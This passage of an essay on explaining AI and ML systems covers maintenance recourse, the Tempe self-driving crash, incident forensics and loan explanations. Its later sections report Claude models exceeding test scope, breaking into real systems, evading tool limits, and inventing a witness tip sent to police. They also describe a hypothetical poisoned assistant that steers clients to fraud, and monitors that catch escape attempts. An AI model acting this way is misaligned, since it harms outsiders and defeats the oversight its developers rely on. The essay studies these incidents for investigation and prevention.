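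They therefore propose searching for the cheapest action instead of the smallest change in readings, and working out everything the action would alter. This requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each quantity depends on the others. Suppose the pump's engineer knows that:

v = (2 + w) × s

Here v is vibration, s is the pump's speed as a fraction of full speed, and w is the extra vibration that wear causes at full speed. The engineer can work out the effect of halving the speed in three steps. She first uses today's readings to infer w, which she cannot observe directly. At full speed v is 6, so w is 4. She then sets s to 0.5, leaves w unchanged, and calculates that v would be 3.

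The calculation has to be about this pump. Halving the speed of a healthy pump would lower its vibration by only 1 millimetre per second, so an average over the plant's pumps, most of them healthy, would badly underestimate the effect on this one. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) makes the general point that advice on an individual case requires counterfactual reasoning about that case, and that the average effect of an action can give a very different answer.

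Even if the readings are calculated correctly, the model's estimate of the pump's chance of failure may be wrong. With vibration at 3 and the bearing still at 75°C, the model estimates a 25% chance, the same as after cooling. Slowing the pump probably helps, because it reduces the load on the bearing. But the model learned what a vibration reading of 3 means from lightly worn pumps running at full speed. This pump is badly worn and running slowly, so its real chance of failure could be well above 25%.

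König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate the general problem with the example of a model that predicts car insurance risk. Careful drivers tend to buy minivans, so the model predicts a lower risk for minivan owners. A reckless driver who buys one lowers their predicted risk without driving any better. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) calls changing the prediction "acceptance" and changing the real state "improvement", and argues that advice should achieve both.

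Advice that achieves only acceptance may also stop working. If the plant put fans on every pump, worn bearings would no longer run hot, and a retrained model would give temperature less weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) proves that acting on the effects of an outcome always changes the relationship the model had learned between inputs and outcome.

König and colleagues propose recommending only actions that address causes. They would still give auditors a full account of the model, including changes that alter its prediction without altering the outcome. The distinction is useful, but the plant supervisor should also hear about the fan, as a warning that someone could silence the alarm by accident.

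It is hard to know the causes well enough to be sure that an action will work. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, show that nobody can guarantee this without the true causal equations, and suggest choosing actions that succeed with high probability given what is known. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) adds that existing methods tend to assume that both the model and the way the world works stay fixed. Engineers are in a better position than most users of counterfactuals, because they know much of the physics and can test an action on a spare pump.

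### Lengthening a machine's predicted life

*SurvCF(t)* (Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues, 2026) applies the counterfactual method to machines that wear out over time. Its main example is a truck that may not last until the end of its assignment. The goal is to find changes in how the truck is used that would let it finish the assignment and reach the workshop.

Their system begins with a neural network that reads a machine's last 20 sets of readings. For each coming interval it gives the hazard, which is the probability that the machine fails in that interval if it has survived until then. Suppose there are three ten-day intervals with hazards of 10%, 20% and 50%. The machine is certain to start the first interval, has a 90% chance of reaching the second and a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8) of reaching the third. Its predicted remaining life over this period is:

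10 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.72) = 26.2 days

The network can also learn from machines that were still working when their records ended. This matters because most machines in a well-run fleet haven't failed.

A second program then alters the 20 sets of readings to raise the predicted life by a chosen percentage. It minimises a weighted sum of four penalties: for falling short of the target, for the size of the changes, for sudden jumps from one reading to the next, and for moving further from the training data. It may alter only the variables the user marked as editable. Afterwards it tries undoing the changes one variable at a time, starting with the smallest change, and keeps each reversal if the prediction still meets the target.

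Karazian and colleagues tested the method on two sets of simulated jet engines and on real records from a fleet of more than 33,000 Scania trucks. The second set of engines, N-CMAPSS, uses conditions recorded on commercial flights.

| Machines | Target for predicted life | Cases that reached it | Editable variables left unchanged | Changes judged plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated engines (C-MAPSS) | +5% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 26.7% |
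| | +50% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| Simulated engines (N-CMAPSS) | +5% | 92.3% | 27.5% | 76.9% |
| | +50% | 0% | 0% | 84.6% |
| Scania trucks | +5% | 37.9% | 15.9% | 95.5% |
| | +50% | 15.2% | 5.7% | 95.5% |

The results are weakest for the real machines, the trucks. The method could add 5% to predicted life for only 38% of them, and it typically had to change most of the editable variables to do so. The paper's conclusion is more favourable than its results. It reports plausibility consistently above 77%, but plausibility on C-MAPSS ranged from 20% to 53%. It also states that the changes typically affect a small fraction of the editable variables, which is true only of the smaller targets on C-MAPSS. The tests also seem to have been small, since the percentages and their reported spreads fit samples of 15 engines, 13 engines and 66 trucks.

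For one truck, the method worked as intended, raising the predicted life from 77 to 97 cycles by altering three of eight counters that record the truck's activity. The counters appear in the published example only as codes such as 171_0, so an outsider can't tell what the driver should do differently, though Scania presumably can.

The larger difficulty is that the neural network that made the prediction is also used to judge whether the counterfactual succeeded. Nobody drove a truck differently to see whether it lasted longer. If trucks doing a certain kind of work happen to be newer, the network may associate that work with a long life, and changing the counter for that work would lengthen the predicted life without helping an old truck. The penalty for implausible readings doesn't prevent this, because it is based on correlations in the training data, not causes. In C-MAPSS, 21 of the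 24 variables are sensor measurements and only three are operating settings, so a counterfactual that lowers a measured temperature may not identify a change that would extend the engine's life.

The altered readings are also from the past, but a driver can change only what the truck does next, after its actual history has already caused wear. For now, the output is best treated as a list of ideas to test. With simulated engines, researchers could rerun the simulation with the suggested settings and see whether the engine lasts longer. The method takes only one or two seconds per machine, so most of the work would be in testing the ideas.

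### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

A plant may have to choose between an accurate opaque model and a less accurate model that helps technicians make cheaper repairs. Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025), in *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*, compare the two by their costs. They use m for the cost of maintenance after an alarm and f for the cost of an unexpected failure. A correct alarm saves f − m, and a false alarm wastes m. So a model saves money if:

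correct alarms × (f − m) > false alarms × m

This simplifies to m/f < precision, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. If maintenance costs half as much as a failure, more than half the alarms have to be correct.

An explanation can lower m, for example by showing the technician which part to replace. If it reduces the cost of maintenance to a fraction α of what it was, the saving from the model becomes:

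correct alarms × f − α × m × all alarms

In a hypothetical example, 100 pumps are going to fail, and each failure would cost $1 million. An opaque model catches 95 of them and gives 5 false alarms. An explainable model catches 80 and gives 20 false alarms. Both lead to 100 repairs.

| Cost of maintenance per alarm | Saving with the opaque model | Saving with the explainable model if repairs get no cheaper | How much cheaper explanations must make repairs to close the gap |
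|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $85 million | $70 million | Impossible |
| $300,000 | $65 million | $50 million | 50% |
| $500,000 | $45 million | $30 million | 30% |

The explainable model misses 15 more failures, which cost $15 million. Since 100 repairs cost $10 million in total, even making them free wouldn't offset that loss. In this example, the explainable model can break even with the other model only if m/f is at least 0.15.

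Hughes and colleagues found a threshold of 0.22 in a simulation that classified 300 components by whether they would fail within 14 days. When maintenance cost half as much as a failure, explanations had to cut maintenance costs by 37% for the explainable model to match the more accurate one. The exact threshold depends on the two models, and the researchers assumed the savings from explanations rather than measuring them. A plant would need to find out how much its own technicians save with explanations before using the formula.

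The formula assumes that every correctly predicted failure is prevented. Under that assumption, accuracy matters more when a failure costs far more than a repair, because m/f is small. This counts against the idea that higher stakes call for explainable models. But the workshop that replaced the wrong part on a train shows that a correct prediction doesn't always prevent a failure. If technicians using the opaque model replaced the wrong part after 20% of its correct alarms, it would prevent only 76 failures. The explainable model would prevent 80 if its explanations always led technicians to the right part, and it would save more money however cheap the repairs were.

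False alarms may also cost less than the basic formula assumes, because a technician usually inspects a machine before repairing it. Hughes and colleagues include a version of the formula with a lower cost for inspections, which helps whichever model gives more false alarms. A plant may not face this choice, since interpretable models are sometimes just as accurate.

### Preventing harm by the model

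A model can cause harm when people act on something false it has learned. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes the best-known example, which comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but a separate model made of readable rules had learned from the same data that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

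The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the model to send patients with asthma home, it would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive. The team decided not to use the neural networks, which had probably learned the same pattern and could have learned other dangerous ones that nobody could see.

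Ordinary testing would not have caught this, because the patients in the test data had also received intensive care. The model was accurate for patients treated in the usual way, and became dangerous only when its predictions were going to change the treatment. The fan on the bearing housing involves a similar mistake, since in both cases somebody uses a model trained on data from one practice to decide on a different practice.

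Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. The rule was a global explanation at level 3, but to understand why the model had learned it, they needed a level 5 answer about how hospitals had treated the patients in the data. A false pattern that matched medical opinion could easily have gone unnoticed.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues used an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and some extra terms for pairs of inputs. The asthma effect appeared again, but this time an expert could correct that part of the model directly. Deleting asthma from the data before training is riskier, because the model could then learn the same false lesson from related inputs, such as asthma drugs.

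A chemical plant could make the same mistake. Suppose its engineers inspect every acid pump weekly, so these pumps rarely fail. A model that uses the type of liquid as an input may learn that acid lowers the risk of failure. If managers then used the model to decide which inspections to cancel, they would start with the acid pumps. An engineer who looked at the model's global attributions beforehand could notice this and ask what the plant had been doing differently for those pumps.

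### Warnings outside the validated range

Other harm comes from using a sound model in conditions where nobody has tested it. EASA calls the conditions for which a company has designed and validated a system its operational design domain. Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* proposes that the system should monitor three things while it is in use:

- whether its inputs are within the domain, in both range and distribution
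- whether its outputs are within the limits of its expected performance
- whether its confidence in an output is at or above a specified level

A model's inputs can fall outside the range of its validation data, or stay within that range but be distributed differently. If engineers validated the pump's model for bearings between 40°C and 85°C, a reading of 90°C is out of range. A month in which every pump runs at 80°C is within range, but if such days were rare in the validation data, the model's average accuracy on that data is weak evidence of how accurate it will be that month. Two readings can also each be within range even though no pump in the data ever showed them together, such as a vibration of 7 millimetres per second and a bearing at 42°C.

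This makes it hard to show that a company has validated the whole domain. Stefani and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, write that EASA requires proof of complete coverage, but that this becomes harder to provide with existing methods as the number of parameters grows. Ten parameters, each divided into ten bands, give ten billion combinations.

A monitor also has to avoid constant warnings. If it flagged every reading in the most extreme 1%, it would flag about 29 of the pump's 2,880 readings on a typical day. It would be more useful to warn the supervisor when the day's average is unusual or when unusual readings persist.

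The checks on inputs and confidence are both necessary, because a model can be confident and wrong outside the range of its training data, as Walker and colleagues found with motor temperatures, and can also have low confidence within that range, for example when a pump is close to the boundary between healthy and failing.

Neither check would have caught the asthma problem, because patients with asthma were common in the data and the model could have been confident about them. The vibration sensor that was wired backwards would also pass, since its false reading of 6 is within the normal range. Monitoring can detect unfamiliar conditions, but someone still has to examine what the model has learned to find false lessons it drew from familiar data.

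EASA also wants the system to record the results of its monitoring. The organisation using the system can then check whether it is operating safely, and the designer can look for gradual changes in the inputs that no single warning would reveal. In its paper for the September 2026 conference, EASA suggests that authorities ask how a company will detect misuse, unexpected behaviour and this kind of drift after a system enters service.

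A warning prevents harm only if the person who receives it knows what to do. Issue 02 therefore says that training and instructions should include procedures for responding to the monitors, and that users should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to act. For the pump, "input outside validated range" wouldn't tell the supervisor what to do. A better message would say that the bearing is hotter than any the engineers tested the model on, that she should ignore the 55%, and that a technician should measure the vibration by hand before anyone decides whether to keep the pump running.

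## Explanations for remedial action after a failure

Suppose the pump breaks apart and injures a technician. Before the accident, the supervisor only had to know whether to stop the pump, and a reliable warning would have been enough. An investigator has to reconstruct what happened, work out why the model produced its estimates, and learn why people at the plant and the supplier designed and ran the system as they did. If the investigator gets the cause wrong, the plant may repair the wrong thing and leave the fault in every other pump that uses the model.

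### What the logs showed in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that a division of Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

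A one-line summary of how the car made decisions could be that it detects an object, classifies it, predicts its path, and slows down or steers away if the object will be in the car's way. That summary fits the fatal trip no better than the roughly 50,000 trips Uber's cars had already made on the same route. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, but someone who had only the summary might guess that they missed her in the dark.

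| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
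| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The software normally predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. But whenever the classification changed, it discarded the earlier positions. It also assumed that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. So the software repeatedly treated the woman walking across the road as a new object with no history of moving sideways. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

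The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The system was supposed to check the hazard during that second, and the operator could take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. By the time it ended, preventing the collision would have required harder braking than the design allowed, and the design also ruled out braking hard only to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert, planned a gradual slowdown and hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

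With this much detail, an investigator can work out which changes would have helped. The car was about 22 metres away when the delay began. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that removing the delay alone would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. If the software had also used the higher limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

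Recognising the pedestrian earlier would have helped far more. Uber simulated the crash with revised software. In the simulation, the software classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided the collision. But the revised software contained several changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the tracking history helped.

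### From the software to the company

The operator told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and was attending to the system's tablet just before the crash. The records contradicted both statements. Her account with a video service had streamed a television show throughout the trip, and the tablet had logged no interaction in the last 19 minutes. A camera inside the car showed her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her.

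An investigation that stopped there would have recommended a more careful operator. NTSB also examined why the car depended so heavily on one person's attention:

- In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.
- Uber could check videos of its operators but rarely did, even though the checks it made had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules. Investigators found no evidence that it had ever checked this operator's videos.
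- Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies.
- Uber's testing division had no safety department and no manager solely responsible for assessing the risks of testing on public roads.

Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its automatic braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulated sensors worked perfectly.

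The most revealing finding is that Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, but the software they supervised made no allowance for them. The training used motorised dummies, and operators routinely encountered real jaywalkers. No analysis of the driving software could have shown that somebody at Uber knew about the hazard and that this knowledge wasn't used in the design.

NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed the company's failings as contributing factors and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture. This ranking is open to question, because NTSB also describes long lapses of attention as a typical effect of supervising automation. If a company can expect operators to stop paying attention, a design that relies on their attention is arguably the more basic fault. The recommendations don't depend on the answer to this question. NTSB addressed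 them to Uber, federal and state authorities and an association of state vehicle regulators, and none to the operator.

### Preventing a recurrence and assigning liability

The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign fault. US law also bars using an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over that accident. Similarly, EASA's guidance on recording data for accident investigations covers official safety investigations but not judicial ones.

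Preventing another accident and assigning liability call for different explanations. For prevention, an investigator looks for anything that someone could change, whether or not anyone was to blame for it. In Tempe, the central reservation had a decorative brick feature that looked like a footpath, and after the crash the city replaced it with rocks that are hard to walk on. That was a sensible precaution even if no rule prohibited the bricks. To assign liability, a court has to decide whether a particular person or company fell short of a legal standard and whether that caused the harm. Its explanation may leave out factors that nobody had a duty to control.

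Keeping the two apart probably makes companies more willing to help safety investigators, who often need that help. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists Uber's chief of staff and a Volvo director as members of the group that examined the driving system. Uber also supplied the data summary and sensor playback that investigators used to build their timeline. The car's recorded movements matched the data from Volvo's separate recorders. But Volvo's recorders held nothing about how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian, so on the most important point the investigators relied on data from the company they were investigating.

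### What has to be recorded

Investigators can reconstruct an accident only if someone arranged the recording beforehand. EASA wants the records to be detailed enough for an investigator to:

- put the system's inputs and outputs in the order they occurred
- identify when communication or cooperation between the system and its user got worse, which may take voice recordings or images of the user's workstation
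- identify any unexpected behaviour that helps to explain the accident.

Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue while the system is operating. An aircraft needs a memory unit that can survive a crash and keep its data for a long time without power. Investigators also need tools and documents to convert the data into a form people can read. Records for routine safety monitoring don't need a crash-proof recorder, but they should show the nature, time and severity of each departure from expected behaviour.

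In the Tempe crash, the explanation for the car's failure lay in its changing classifications and predicted paths. If Uber had stored only the sensor data and the commands to the brakes and steering, investigators would have seen the car detect something and drive on. So a system built in stages should record what each stage passes to the next. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands might have no such readable steps to record, which is a reason to prefer separate stages when an accident could kill someone.

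*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists other records that concern the organisation, including design changes made after a system enters service, documented safeguards, assumptions about risk, and the process for approving decisions. For the pump, the plant should keep the readings exactly as the model received them, the model's version and output, the alarm line in force, and a record of what the supervisor saw and did. It should also keep the electrician's service record. Without it, an investigator might blame the model for an alarm that a backwards sensor had caused.

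The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Sidhu and colleagues report that providers must notify authorities of a serious incident within 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone dies and 15 days otherwise. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has happened. If the pump's model missed a failing bearing that a technician then found by chance, the plant might not have to report it, although investigators could learn as much about the model from the near miss as from an accident.

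### How access limits what an investigator can conclude

An investigator may have good records and still be unable to examine the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with an invented incident. A financial firm uses an assistant built on another company's language model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction, which three parties then investigate.

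| Investigator | What it can examine | What it concludes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's provider (white-box access) | The weights, the training data and the training process | Someone had planted harmful examples in the data used to fine-tune the model, and these led to the steering | High |
| The financial firm (grey-box access) | Logs, prompts, stored documents and records of the assistant's actions | The suspect document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
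| The regulator (black-box access) | Inputs and outputs | The assistant behaved harmfully in a systematic way, but the cause could lie in the model or in its inputs | Low |

Unless the firm logs each request, it loses the exact text the model received, which is often the first evidence to disappear. It therefore has to set up logging before anything goes wrong. The weights and training data last longest but usually stay with the provider, so the firm has to ask for the provider's help after a failure.

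In the example, the regulator later learns that the provider has updated the model, so any new tests would run on a different model from the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a verifiable, dated record that links each output to the model version, settings and stored documents used to produce it. Nobody has yet established a standard way to do this.

Their confidence ratings need some qualification. The provider has the best evidence, but it may also have the strongest reason to blame the firm's documents instead of its own model. Its methods for tracing behaviour to training data are approximate and hard for anyone else to reproduce, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge. The provider's conclusion should count as high-confidence only if an independent examiner can repeat the test. The regulator is also better placed than its "low" rating suggests. With dated transcripts,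 it could be quite sure that the assistant recommended the fraudulent product, which is sometimes enough to order the firm to switch the assistant off.

A recent case shows one way to combine different kinds of access. In August 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had taken actions beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test in 9 of the 43 runs AISI conducted, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic then investigated the behaviour and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report, so readers could compare the developer's explanation with one from outside the company.

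### When the system is an AI agent

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, for example by using a web browser, so its mistakes can affect people who have never heard of it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that aviation and other industries use to trace an error back through its causes. They distinguish three types of cause:

- System factors come from development and apply wherever people use the agent. They include its training data, its training method, its standing instructions and the code that connects it to its tools.
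- Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as unclear instructions, excessive access to tools or a malicious web page.
- Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. They are closest to the incident, and system and contextual factors lead to them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

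An Anthropic Claude model submitted a false tip through an online form for information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that this happened on 18 July, when the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the site contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators.

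The table applies the framework to the tip. The missing instruction and the live internet access are facts from Anthropic's account, and the other causes are hypotheses.

| Type of cause | Possible cause | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training had rewarded the model for completing tasks even if it had to invent details | Training records, and the same task given to a model with different training |
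| Contextual factor | The instructions allowed form submissions, and the model had live internet access | The full instructions and tool settings, and a rerun on a copy of the site with submissions forbidden |
| Cognitive error | The model did not take into account that real police officers might act on the tip | The model's written reasoning, and a rerun that states clearly that the form is real |

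Adding the missing instruction is easy, but the explanation should go further. A list of forbidden actions will always leave something out, and most people would know not to invent a murder witness without a rule against it. If the model still files false tips when its instructions make clear that the form is real, the instructions were not the main cause.

Anthropic ran this kind of test on more serious incidents, in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A mistaken belief that the targets were imaginary can't be the whole explanation for the break-ins, at least for Claude Mythos 5. When researchers edited one transcript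 to make it clearer that the situation was real, that model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions.

These incidents took a long time to find. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. One of the break-ins, in January 2026, went unnoticed until August. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set only while gathering material for METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious.

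The wider search is reassuring, though a Claude model reviewing other Claude models might overlook the same things. People also remain an important source of reports, and Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Besides affecting the victims, a delay can make the failure harder to explain, because logs may expire and developers may replace the model in the meantime.

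### What a model's internals can add

White-box access would be more valuable if researchers could reliably read a network's reasons from its internal activity, which they can't yet do. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain its models completely, because this had proved so difficult. The team now favours safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic uses them in its production monitors, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

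An investigator should therefore treat a reading of a model's internals as a lead. If a reading suggested that Claude Haiku 4.5 had represented the police form as a practice exercise, that would be a good reason to rerun the task with the page clearly marked as real. The result would be stronger evidence than the reading. Tools for reading internals could be especially useful when a model's written reasoning is sparse or leaves out what drove the action.

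Examining a model's internals also can't replace the rest of the investigation. Even a perfect account of the network that filed the false tip would not explain why Anthropic had given it live internet access, or why nobody noticed for weeks.

### What courts need

Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, consider civil claims for harm caused by autonomous systems. An injured person who sues the producer generally has to prove the product was defective, for example because a sensor failed or because the developers had not trained the system for the conditions it encountered. If she sues the user, she usually has to prove the user breached a duty. In both cases she also has to prove that the defect or breach caused the harm.

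These questions require evidence that an explanation of a single output doesn't contain. A court may want the failure rate of the whole fleet, since one error doesn't show that a design is defective. It may also ask what the producer told users before and during operation, which Buiten and colleagues call second-order explanations. In a case like Tempe, a court judging the operator would want to know what her training taught her about the system's limits and when the car alerted her. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help, but the NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

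A court doesn't always need to know how the model reached its output. If an algorithm discriminates against a group, the legal question may be whether the outcome violated their rights, whatever the training data looked like. Selling a system for conditions in which the producer never tested it may be enough to show a defect. Buiten and colleagues argue that producers should not be able to escape liability by saying, "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know", and should have to explain how they dealt with the system's unpredictability. This seems fair, because a company that can't explain a particular output can still produce its test results, risk assessments and records of earlier failures.

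Buiten and colleagues are cautious about using counterfactual explanations as evidence, because existing methods don't reliably separate causes from correlations. A counterfactual can also be true of the model and still miss the cause of the harm, as with the backwards sensor. Buiten and colleagues also suggest that a court could hold it against a producer that a more explainable design was available and reasonable. Rudin's weaker rule for regulators would help by putting the accuracy of interpretable alternatives on record before anyone got hurt.

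### From a finding to a remedy

The first step after a serious failure is usually to stop using the system or limit what it can do, because nobody knows the cause yet. Uber suspended its road tests everywhere the day after the crash and resumed them nine months later. The company should also save an exact copy of the system before changing anything, or investigators will test a model that wasn't involved. The remedy should then depend on what the investigators find.

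| Finding | Remedy | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A part, connection or programmed rule is faulty | Repair it | Replay the recorded failure, and inspect other systems with the same part or rule |
| The model learned something false from its data | Retrain it with corrected data | Test the old and new models on the same unfamiliar cases |
| The system is safe only in some conditions, or the cause is still uncertain | Restrict where it operates, what it can reach or what it may do without approval | Make sure that something other than the model enforces the limit |
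| The failure could cause severe harm again, and no available repair or limit would reliably prevent it | Withdraw it | Make sure that whatever replaces it is safer |

Retraining the model does not fix every failure of an AI system. In Tempe, retraining might have enabled the software to recognise a woman with a bicycle. But the software was also programmed to discard an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and that rule would have caused the same trouble with the next object that was hard to classify. Uber changed the rule so that the software keeps the object's earlier positions. It also let the software predict that pedestrians may cross anywhere, removed the one-second delay, and worked with Volvo to keep Volvo's automatic braking on.

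Other changes followed from the findings about people. Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also restricted its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. At the same rate of braking, a car travelling at 25 mph stops in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so the lower speed offers some protection against faults nobody has found yet.

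Anthropic has so far responded to its incidents mainly with restrictions. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. These measures make sense while the causes remain uncertain, but they protect outsiders only during testing. A model that would invent a witness statement whenever its instructions don't forbid it needs retraining before anyone gives it a browser and access to a customer's account.

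## What people affected by a decision are owed

Accident investigators and courts can demand a company's records, but someone whose bank has refused her a loan may have only a letter. The letter's contents should depend on whether she wants to understand the decision, contest it or get a different result next time.

### One refusal and three uses for an explanation

In an invented case, a woman applies for a $10,000 loan. The bank's model estimates a 14% chance that she won't repay it. The bank lends only when the estimate is below 10%, so its software refuses her. An engineer who altered her application and ran the model again would get these results:

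| Change to the application | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | Refused |
| Her income is $400 a month higher | 9% | Approved |
| She asks for $6,000 instead of $10,000 | 9% | Approved |
| Her credit record shows no missed payment | 8% | Approved |

In fact she has never missed a payment. A credit agency put somebody else's on her record by mistake.

To understand the refusal, she needs the main reasons in ordinary words, which is a level 3 answer. One sentence is enough to tell her that the loan is large for her income and that her record shows a missed payment.

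To contest a bank's refusal of credit, an applicant needs details she can check. These include the date of any missed payment, the agency that reported it, whether the refusal depended on it, and who at the bank can change the decision. If she suspects that the model treats her whole neighbourhood unfairly, she also needs evidence about other applicants.

To get a different result next time, she needs to know what she can change and have some assurance that those changes will still work when she reapplies. Even if the missed payment had been real, knowing about it wouldn't have helped, because she couldn't undo it.

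An explanation that serves one of these purposes can fail another. If the bank tells her only that it would have lent her $6,000, she may take the smaller loan and never discover the error on her record, which could count against her with every other lender.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading judgment on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

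A mobile operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too poor. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic to her. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court arguing that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. In 2019 a federal court decided that this explanation was not enough.

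The City of Vienna had to enforce the judgment but thought the agency had already done its duty, so CK still got no further information. When she challenged the city, a Viennese court noticed that the score the agency had shown her indicated very good credit. The "equal weighting" explanation therefore didn't seem to be about the assessment that had lost her the contract.

An expert appointed by that court wanted the agency to disclose its mathematical formula, CK's data, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so CK could check the explanation. The Viennese court then asked the Court of Justice how much information the GDPR requires.

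The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in producing the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency also couldn't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

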